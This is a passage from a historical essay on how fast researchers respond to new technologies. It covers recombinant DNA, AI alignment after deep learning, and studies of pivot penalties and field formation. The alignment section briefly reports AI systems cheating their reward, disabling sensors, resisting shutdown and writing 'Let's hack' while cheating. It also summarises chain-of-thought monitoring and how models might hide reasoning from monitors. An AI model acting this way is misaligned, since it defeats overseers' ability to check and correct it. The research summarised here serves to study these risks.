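Precedent does not seem to have made biologists notice danger sooner. The Napa group closely followed the example of the 1975 Asilomar meeting and included two of its organisers, yet it met two and a half years after the CRISPR paper. Counting from the gene-edited monkeys, its call took about as long as Berg's. In the flu case, journalists and a standing government board raised the alarm, and the researchers who had done the experiments responded to it. The mirror life group saw the danger after talking to immunologists and ecologists, which it could have done without knowing about Asilomar. Precedent probably helped more with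 deciding how to respond. Scientists who were already worried knew that they could publish a joint letter, call a pause and hold a meeting, and that funders would respect them for it.

Existing institutions shortened the time to a first rule. In 1974 the NIH had to set up a committee and invent a system of containment levels. By 2012 officials could add a review to the conditions on grants, and in 2026 they could restrict mirror life in a footnote to a policy they were already writing on another subject. Without the argument over gain-of-function research, a rule on mirror life might have taken much longer.

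Rules that officials can issue quickly are also easy to replace. No American policy on dangerous pathogens has lasted as long as the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines. The agency revised them many times over nearly fifty years, and proposed replacing them only in August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The guidelines lasted partly because biologists came to agree about the evidence, which virologists have not done for flu. Legislation would be harder to undo than a funding policy. The US government acknowledges that it would need a law to stop privately funded gain-of-function research, but so far it has promised only that a working group will explore the options.

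## AI alignment after deep learning, 2012 to 2026

AI alignment researchers, like computer security researchers in 1983, already had a research programme when a new technology made other problems urgent. That technology, deep learning, uses neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and training adjusts millions of these weights until the network makes fewer mistakes. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, so nobody can simply look up what it will do in a new situation. Early alignment work mostly left open how engineers would build an AI system. Researchers at MIRI and a few similar groups studied an idealised rational agent, which scores every possible outcome with a utility function U and picks the action with the highest expected score:

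expected score of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

They asked, for example, whether such an agent would let its owners switch it off.

### Pictures in 2012, games in 2015

The usual starting point for deep learning is the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses to identify the object in each photograph. According to the official results, a neural network from the University of Toronto missed 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the next team. The Toronto team had used extra training pictures, but its network missed only 16.4 percent of the time without them.

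Computer vision researchers changed their methods almost at once. The timeline in KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash* dates the full 2012 ImageNet results to 13 October and reports that the vast majority of entries used deep networks in 2013, and almost all in 2014. Computer vision researchers could see from an annual contest what they lost by keeping their old methods, whereas alignment researchers had nothing comparable.

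There is a good case for starting the count later for alignment, because the 2012 network labelled pictures, whereas alignment is mainly about systems that act. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) noted that a system that only outputs a recommendation usually has limited potential to cause harm. The first trend it cited as a reason for more safety research was the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. In February 2015 DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, published a deep network that had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score. This showed publicly that deep learning could produce an agent that works towards a goal. DeepMind had circulated an early version in December 2013, and counting from then would make the lags 14 months longer.

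Wide use came later still, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a reasonable marker for it. The technology's conception is not a very useful start date, because researchers were building simple neural networks in the 1950s.

### Four responses

In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with ours. The book brought the danger to a much larger audience, but it is weak evidence that people were responding to deep learning. Bostrom considered several routes to such machines, including copying a human brain in software, and his main argument does not depend on which one succeeds. The general worry was also older. Amodei and colleagues cite a paper from more than twenty years earlier urging AI researchers to formalize Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not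 harm people.

Joint action came in January 2015, when MIRI's researchers met people who were building deep networks at a conference in Puerto Rico (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). All three founders of DeepMind were on the organising committee, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the 2012 network, attended. The sessions, which were closed to journalists, covered jobs, law, when human-level AI might arrive and whether machines could rapidly improve themselves.

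Within days, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The institute's *January 2015 newsletter* announced a 10 million dollar donation from Elon Musk for a research programme. One of the resulting grants supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so the meeting led fairly directly to the next marker.

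*Concrete Problems*, which appeared in June 2016, was the first broad analysis of alignment to start from modern machine learning. Its authors, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, described five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot:

- The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera.
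- It needs to learn which stray objects people want to keep, without asking about every one.
- It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

They suggested experiments for each problem. A year later, in June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reported a working method for training a network when nobody can write down the right reward. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. One network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a reward, and another learns behaviour that earns as much of the predicted reward as possible. If the two clips have total predicted rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that the person prefers the first is

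P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73 percent. People giving feedback typically needed only three to five seconds per comparison, and 30 minutes to five hours of their time was enough to teach most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested. In about an hour, they could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward would be hard to write by hand.

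### Intervals and reorientation

The table gives the lags in months.

| Start date | Widely read warning (*Superintelligence*, July 2014) | Joint action (Puerto Rico, Jan 2015) | First analysis (*Concrete Problems*, June 2016) | Working method (human preferences, June 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet result (Oct 2012) | 21 | 27 | 44 | 56 |
| Atari agent (Feb 2015) | −7 | −1 | 16 | 28 |
| ChatGPT (Nov 2022) | −100 | −94 | −77 | −65 |

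Of these four responses, the 2017 paper comes closest to reorientation. It started from deep networks and tested a remedy on them, and OpenAI later used a later version of the method to train ChatGPT. But one paper cannot show what most alignment researchers were doing. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI had so far "not focused much on applications to modern machine learning", and the 2017 paper gives no evidence that this had changed.

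*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, first circulated in 2022, could support a much later date for the field's turn to deep learning. It restates older worries about deception and power-seeking for networks that developers train on large amounts of data and then adjust. If researchers still needed that restatement in 2022, the field may not have fully turned by 2017. Or researchers may have turned to deep learning by then but concentrated on game-playing agents, and had to change focus again when language models overtook those agents.

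The field could therefore have reoriented anywhere from 2017 to 2022, a lag of roughly five to ten years from ImageNet or two to seven from the Atari agent. Much of the uncertainty comes from who counts as an alignment researcher. Many of the people who did the new work came from machine learning, so the field changed partly because new people joined it. Those who already worked on AI risk in 2012 changed direction more slowly and less completely.

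### Grace's comparison with Asilomar

For her 2015 study of Asilomar, Grace talked to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about why work on AI risk looked unpromising to him. She took six characteristics from that conversation and checked whether Asilomar shared them. If a successful effort had the same characteristics, they would be a weaker reason to give up on work on AI risk.

| Characteristic of AI safety work | What Grace found at Asilomar |
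|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Partly shared. The organisms would be new, but the likely precautions, such as gloves and quarantine, were familiar |
| Few eminent scientists are worried | Not shared. Some of the most respected people in the field led the effort, though others opposed it |
| The prediction is complicated | Shared. The arguments were speculative and drew on several disciplines |
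| The remedy helps only if the danger is real | Mostly shared, except that better laboratory safety was useful anyway |
| People get little feedback on whether their efforts work | Probably shared. Nobody can easily recall a germ that has escaped |
| Work starts fifteen years or more before the danger | Not shared. She found no sign of preparation for dangers that far off |

Only the last of these is directly about timing, and it limits what Asilomar can show about speed. The biologists took thirteen months after Boyer's talk to ask for a pause on experiments they could already do. In 2015 most alignment researchers were trying to prepare for machines they expected decades later. The biologists never attempted that task, so the comparison can't show that the alignment researchers were slower.

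The difference in scientific support probably affected the speed of the response. Grace noted that AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk, and outsiders need time to persuade a field's researchers to act.

Grace also found no earlier research that had prepared the biologists for recombinant DNA, although broader discussions of scientific ethics had helped. This weakens the case for early alignment theory as groundwork for a quick response later, since the biologists responded quickly without comparable preparation. But it is a single case, and the biologists could limit the danger with equipment and procedures they mostly understood.

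### Whether alignment researchers were slow

Critics say that alignment researchers spent the years after 2012 on theory that had little to do with the systems engineers were building. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, an online essay about a feared sudden jump in AI abilities, makes this criticism of "agent foundations", the study of idealised agents. According to the essay, this research began before deep learning became dominant and still assumes almost nothing about how real systems work. The research helped frame the alignment problem but made little progress on solving it, and MIRI partly abandoned it as a result.

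One reply is that nobody could have known in 2012 how important deep learning would become. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs, and let them choose as many as they liked (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
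| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

The survey supports the claim that experts disagreed. It drew 170 responses from about 550 invitations, many of them from philosophers or enthusiasts for general AI. But the 29 highly cited AI authors who answered did not favour neural networks noticeably more than the others did. Still, about four in ten respondents chose neural networks, enough to justify some work on them. Expert disagreement also quickly became a weaker excuse after 2012. By 2014 nearly every ImageNet team had switched to neural networks, and in early 2015 anyone could read about the Atari agent.

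MIRI's own reasons were partly misjudgement and partly choice. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had expected a method other than neural networks to reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go, which DeepMind's networks did in 2016. MIRI's researchers also doubted that anyone could make deep learning safe, so they looked for a kind of AI that would be easier to align, though they admitted that they would probably fail. Better information about neural networks could have corrected Yudkowsky's forecast without necessarily changing MIRI's decision to look for an alternative.

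Defenders of the early theory also argue that it was meant to outlast any particular method, since a result about every agent that maximises a utility function should hold whether engineers build the agent from logic or from neural networks. The theory did last in one respect, because Amodei and colleagues took up several problems that theorists had already discussed, including agents that tamper with their own reward, agents that resist shutdown and how to limit an agent's side effects. They turned some of these problems into experiments on machine learning systems.

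The theory is harder to defend as a source of solutions. A trained network does not come with a utility function that anyone can inspect, so a proof about utility functions may not apply to it. Computer security researchers had a similar problem when the proofs they applied to the internet were about a single computer with one owner. The alignment theorists could still be right that deep learning is unsafe, but that would not mean they had found an alternative.

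The third reply is that other researchers had already done a good deal of work relevant to safe machine learning before 2016. Christiano and colleagues list studies from 2009 onwards in which programs learned from human feedback, and say their method follows the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) counts 170 papers in the literature that *Concrete Problems* surveyed.

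But that literature was uneven. Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier work on safe exploration and on systems that meet unfamiliar conditions, but less on side effects and on agents that cheat their reward function, two problems closer to what alignment researchers worried about. The earlier studies of human feedback were also small. The 2012 and 2014 papers used tasks with at most four degrees of freedom, and another 2012 study used simulated feedback instead of real people. Christiano and colleagues had to adapt the idea to much larger problems, which they could hardly have done before deep reinforcement learning worked.

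The case that alignment researchers were slow is therefore strongest for 2014 to 2016, when deep learning's importance was becoming clear and they had produced few experiments. Counting all 56 months from ImageNet to the human-feedback paper as delay is too harsh, because for over two of those years no Atari agent had been published and researchers had little reason to single out deep learning as the way to build agents.

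### Reasoning models and agents

More recent events help test whether the field has become faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Ten months later, in July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should use these chains to watch for misbehaviour and take care not to lose the ability to do so. The 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and several non-profits. Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three people who built the 2012 network, endorsed the paper.

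The argument depends on the design of the transformer, the usual kind of language model, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones within a single step. To use a result from a late layer in further reasoning, the model has to write something down and read it back. A hard enough task therefore requires it to put some of its reasoning into text, which people can usually understand because the model learned from human writing. Another program can read that text and flag anything suspicious. Researchers had already caught models writing "Let's hack" in their reasoning while cheating on a task.

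Developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. If they reward a model only for correct answers, its reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out what looks bad. They could also adopt new designs that reason without words. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to find ways of measuring how well people can monitor a model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release it.

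Ten months is shorter than the 27 between ImageNet and the Puerto Rico conference. The 16 months between the Atari agent and *Concrete Problems* are a fairer comparison, because both intervals end with a paper that set out a research agenda, and the improvement over that is modest. Part of the improvement may come from access, since many of the later paper's authors worked for companies that were building reasoning models, and some of them probably knew about the technology before September 2024. Researchers had also already published tests in 2023 of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, so the lag for the first analysis is negative.

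The first analysis of autonomous agents came about nine years before such agents were common. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described agents that cheat their reward, and gave growing autonomy as a reason to study them. Language models that could carry out long computer tasks on their own became common only around 2025. By then, researchers were finding the predicted behaviour in real systems. They knew from the early analysis what to look for, but it did not give them a reliable way to prevent the behaviour, and Korbak and colleagues concede that reading a model's reasoning will miss some cases.

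The position paper by Korbak and colleagues also falls far short of showing that the field has reoriented. A position paper can appear quickly because its authors only have to agree on what others should do, and this one gives their own views, not their employers'. They describe the understanding of the subject as "still in its infancy". Evidence of reorientation would be that most new alignment research started from reasoning models, or that developers routinely turned down designs that made their models harder to monitor.

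Some follow-up work began soon. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* appeared in October 2025, thirteen months after o1-preview. It proposes having a language model grade each chain of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These are proxies for only two aspects of monitorability, and the paper still treats efficient measurement as an open problem. Researchers may not have long to solve it, because developers could switch to models that reason without words, which would leave little text to measure.

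## What slows researchers who change direction

The fields in the earlier histories are well known, so their delays may not be typical. Economists have studied how researchers change direction using large collections of papers, patents and grant applications, most of which no historian will write about. They measured how much a researcher loses by changing subject, how much a funder has to pay for the change, and how far established scientists keep newcomers out. They did not measure response lags, but their results give a rough idea of how quickly an ordinary field can change direction.

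### Skills that lose their value

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in the *Nature* paper *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far authors had moved from their earlier subjects in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals an author cites in a new paper with the journals the same author cited before:

size of pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of citations

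The result is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the author cites none of the earlier journals. An author who used to cite a logic journal and a cryptography journal equally, and now cites the cryptography journal and a networking journal equally, scores 0.5.

Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new areas, which suggests that it does not arise only because people change subject when their old work is going badly.

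In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised its data but thought it didn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer questioned the use of journals instead of fields and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result. For example, if readers take longer to notice work by a newcomer, early citation counts will exaggerate the pivot penalty.

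The penalty for changing direction is a loss of impact, which gives researchers a reason to delay. In her *Self sustaining fields literature review*, Megan Kinniment reports that publishing a steady stream of safe papers in a familiar area seems to be a good way to collect citations. She also cites a study in which scientists took more risks than they would have if they had only wanted citations. Researchers who had spent years on formal proofs for the Orange Book stood to lose the use of much of their skill, and some would have hesitated to change direction even if they agreed that the internet mattered more.

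Younger researchers have less past work to leave behind, but changing discipline sets them back too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes are at a disadvantage if they are changing discipline. Those who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage at admission, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Members of a field that needs outside skills could therefore help with little effort by recommending applicants from other disciplines.

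### The price of a new subject

Money can make up for some of this loss. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used NIH calls for proposals on particular topics to estimate how much it takes. The agency sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each call, according to his LSE article *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. Both the money and the similarity affected whether scientists applied, but similarity mattered much more, according to the American Economic Association.

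Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The two figures imply a starting grant of about $330,000 a year. At that rate, moving 50 researchers the same distance would cost an extra $50 million a year.

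A funder can usually do better than this because it seldom needs particular people and can take those most willing to move. Myers also found that more productive scientists went after the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. Redirecting research may therefore still be a good use of money, but his estimates show that a funder who offers the usual grant for an unusual topic will mostly hear from people already working on something close to it.

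Grants also slow researchers down. The American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* reports that grants typically last four years and that about one application in five succeeds. A scientist who has just won a grant on the old subject may have little freedom to switch until it ends, and may then need several attempts to win one on the new subject.

### Leaders and outsiders

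The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* From a list of 12,935 eminent American researchers, they picked out 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61.

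They defined a subfield as the set of articles most similar in content to one of the dead scientist's recent papers, using keywords and words from titles and abstracts. This gave 3,076 subfields. They matched these with 31,142 subfields around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, choosing papers from the same journal and year with similar citation counts. For a 1998 paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, one of the matches was a paper on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson. The estimate is then a difference between two changes:

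effect of a death = change in output in the star's subfields − change in the matched subfields

The subtraction removes trends common to both groups, such as the tendency of a subfield to grow and then fade.

After a star scientist died, former co-authors published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6 percent on average. Many of the new authors came from other fields. They drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

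Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. Fewer than one in a hundred stars sat on an NIH grant review panel. Azoulay and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that a star's collaborators could go on discouraging entry after the star's death, especially in tight-knit fields or where the collaborators had influence over grants and publication.

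This supports Planck less than the title suggests. If outsiders publish 8.6 percent more after a star dies, they were publishing about 8 percent less while the star lived, which would hardly stall a subfield. The effect on which ideas people pursue may be larger, since the newcomers worked from different sources. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. Enabling technologies are hard to ignore once they work, so those studies may be a better guide to them than a study of ordinary progress in biomedicine.

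### How long new fields take to form

Sometimes most established researchers stay in their field while a new field forms alongside it. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment measured how long this took for ten academic fields, each trying to develop a technology. They counted from the *origin year*, when somebody first deliberately explored the technology, so an idea that nobody worked on did not count. They stopped at the year the field became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and skilled people without relying on a particular small group. Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* gives their reasons for each date.

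| Field | Self-sustaining by | Event they used to date it |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion reactors | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought the researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Developers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
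| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two teams published working circuits in the same issue of *Nature* |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | A US nanotechnology initiative began, and several groups were active |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | A prototype burger went on public show |

Eight of the ten fields took between 5 and 63 years to become self-sustaining, with a median of 18. The other two had still not done so after 31 and 40 years. Leaving them out makes fields look faster than they are, since counting them as unfinished raises the median to 22.5 years.

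These figures are rough. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches, and they favoured large fields they already knew or could easily read about. They say in the project's *Overview* that choosing the milestone years needed the most subjective judgement.

The variation between fields is more informative than the median because it shows that a new field can form quickly when its tools and people already exist elsewhere. Genetic circuits took only five years because biologists had spent the 1970s and 1980s improving their tools for working with DNA, and DARPA added money in 1997. In DNA nanotechnology, Ned Seeman worked largely alone for 20 years until the techniques were good enough to attract other groups.

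Researchers building quantum computers responded to Shor's algorithm sooner than the cryptographers defending against them. On Snodin and Kinniment's dates, the 1994 algorithm turned quantum computing from a small theoretical subject into a self-sustaining field within two years, largely because it alarmed the US government into funding quantum computers. Cryptographers held their first workshop on resisting those computers ten years after that. They already had an established field with plenty of other problems, so they were under less pressure to organise a new one.

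The two fields that never became self-sustaining both lacked a prototype and met opposition from mainstream scientists. One was atomically precise manufacturing, the attempt to build objects atom by atom. Muehlhauser suggests that advocates of the closely related field of molecular nanotechnology may have provoked some of the opposition by courting the public before they had done much technical work and by disparaging chemists. Two cases are weak evidence, but people who study a danger in advance often have no working example to show either, and their warnings can sound like an attack on the researchers whose help they need.

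Deliberate effort can help researchers change direction faster. Muehlhauser found that funders trying to build a field usually used obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and research centres, and that these often worked. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, set up with a foundation's money in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser adds that the funders of bioethics were lucky to have so much influence.

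### Months for a warning, years for reorientation

A first warning takes one person who understands the danger and is willing to say so, as Pollack did by telephone. A first analysis takes a few people with the right knowledge and some free time. RAND's four analysts briefed the Air Force about three months after they started studying the hydrogen bomb. Nobody in these cases had to retrain or give up a career.

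Rules can also change quickly if an institution is ready to issue them. According to the history of bioethics that Muehlhauser quotes, only 4.3 percent of the larger American hospitals in one survey had an ethics committee in 1983. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set up committees and published a model bill for doing so. By 1985, 60 percent of hospitals had one, although few committee members can have had any training in ethics.

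Reorientation is slower because it requires most of the field to be working on the new technology. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, none of whom changes subject, and eight retire each year. Their replacements have PhDs on the new technology, which take five years, so the first arrive five years after its public demonstration. Filling half the posts takes a little over six more years, so the field reorients after about 11 years. If funders instead hire 30 people a year who already know the technology from a neighbouring field, the newcomers outnumber the original 100 in less than three and a half years.

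Neither number includes the time it takes to publish. Kinniment explains that forecasts of which research topics will grow work poorly over periods shorter than two years, because many of the papers that will appear in that time are already under way. Paper counts therefore show a change of direction later than researchers decided to make it.

The delays in this table are inferences from the studies' results.

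| What slows researchers | Delay to expect | Response marker it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised skill | Months for an analysis by people who already have the skills, and several years before converts match specialists | First analysis, reorientation |
| Funding | Up to four years for researchers in the middle of a grant, less if a funder has uncommitted money | Reorientation |
| Deference to leaders | Slightly slower entry by outsiders for as long as the leader is active, which can be decades | Reorientation |
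| Training time | About five years for the first new PhDs, and ten or more before they are a majority | Reorientation |

Deference to leaders in a field can also shorten a delay, as it probably did when eminent biologists called for the 1974 moratorium. Researchers act together sooner when a leader takes the danger seriously, but they may avoid the subject for years if a leader dismisses it.

Waiting for evidence also accounts for some of the delay. Kinniment describes one of the better methods for predicting which research areas will grow quickly over three years. It scored about 0.25 on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses, which means it made about three of these errors for every correct prediction. A field that moved researchers based on such forecasts would often move them to the wrong areas.

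### The rush into COVID-19 research

In 2020, scientists from almost every discipline began publishing on COVID-19 within months. They had an unusually strong reason, and governments quickly offered money. Many scientists also had time because the pandemic had closed their laboratories. Journals published the papers faster than usual.

COVID-19 research was published quickly, but its quality suffered. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) compared 686 clinical papers on COVID-19 with earlier papers from the same journals. Journals accepted the COVID-19 papers after 13 days, compared with 110 days for the earlier ones, and the COVID-19 papers scored lower on quality for every type of study. In the best-known failure, *The Lancet* published a study in May 2020 suggesting that the drug hydroxychloroquine was harming patients. The World Health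 Organization paused a trial of the drug within days. The journal retracted the study about two weeks after publishing it, because its authors could not vouch for the data.

The comparison does not separate the effects of haste from those of inexperience. Hill and colleagues found that papers on COVID-19 had less impact when their authors had moved further from their earlier work, which is some evidence that inexperience matters. The most valuable results came largely from people who had not moved far. Specialists in clinical trials at Oxford showed by June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The RNA vaccines that reached patients that December came from a field that, by Snodin and Kinniment's dating, had been self-sustaining for 15 years.

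The pandemic shows that researchers can change subject in months if the danger is obvious and funding is available. It is a poor model for future dangers, where researchers have neither the same urgency nor the data. It also suggests that a field gains more from having a few specialists ready beforehand than from recruiting many people in an emergency.

### From large sciences to small fields

Most of this evidence comes from biomedicine, where one agency pays for much of the American research and thousands of scientists compete for grants. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Nuclear strategy in 1952 and AI alignment in 2012 each had few specialists and few funders, so individual decisions mattered far more than in a typical life science.

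Small fields probably have an advantage in funding, because a donation that would barely be noticed in biomedicine can pay for a large share of their work, as Musk's $10 million did for AI safety in 2015. Myers's estimate of how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics may also be too high for people who chose their field because a danger worried them, since they have a reason to change topics when the danger changes.

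Leaders probably have more influence in small fields. Where there are only two or three institutions, a newcomer who disagrees with the best-known researcher may have nowhere else to apply. Evidence from tight-knit subfields also suggests this. But people who disagree can leave and work on the danger from a neighbouring discipline, as many of those who brought machine learning into alignment research did. They had to change direction less than the existing specialists, because they already knew the technology and only had to learn about the danger.

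The pivot penalty is the hardest result to apply to risk-focused fields, because it measures only impact within research. In a field that exists to reduce a danger, a rough early paper on the right problem can be worth more than a polished one on a problem the new technology has made obsolete. Citation counts would not reflect this difference, and a field that judged its members by them would give its most skilled people a reason to be the last to change direction.
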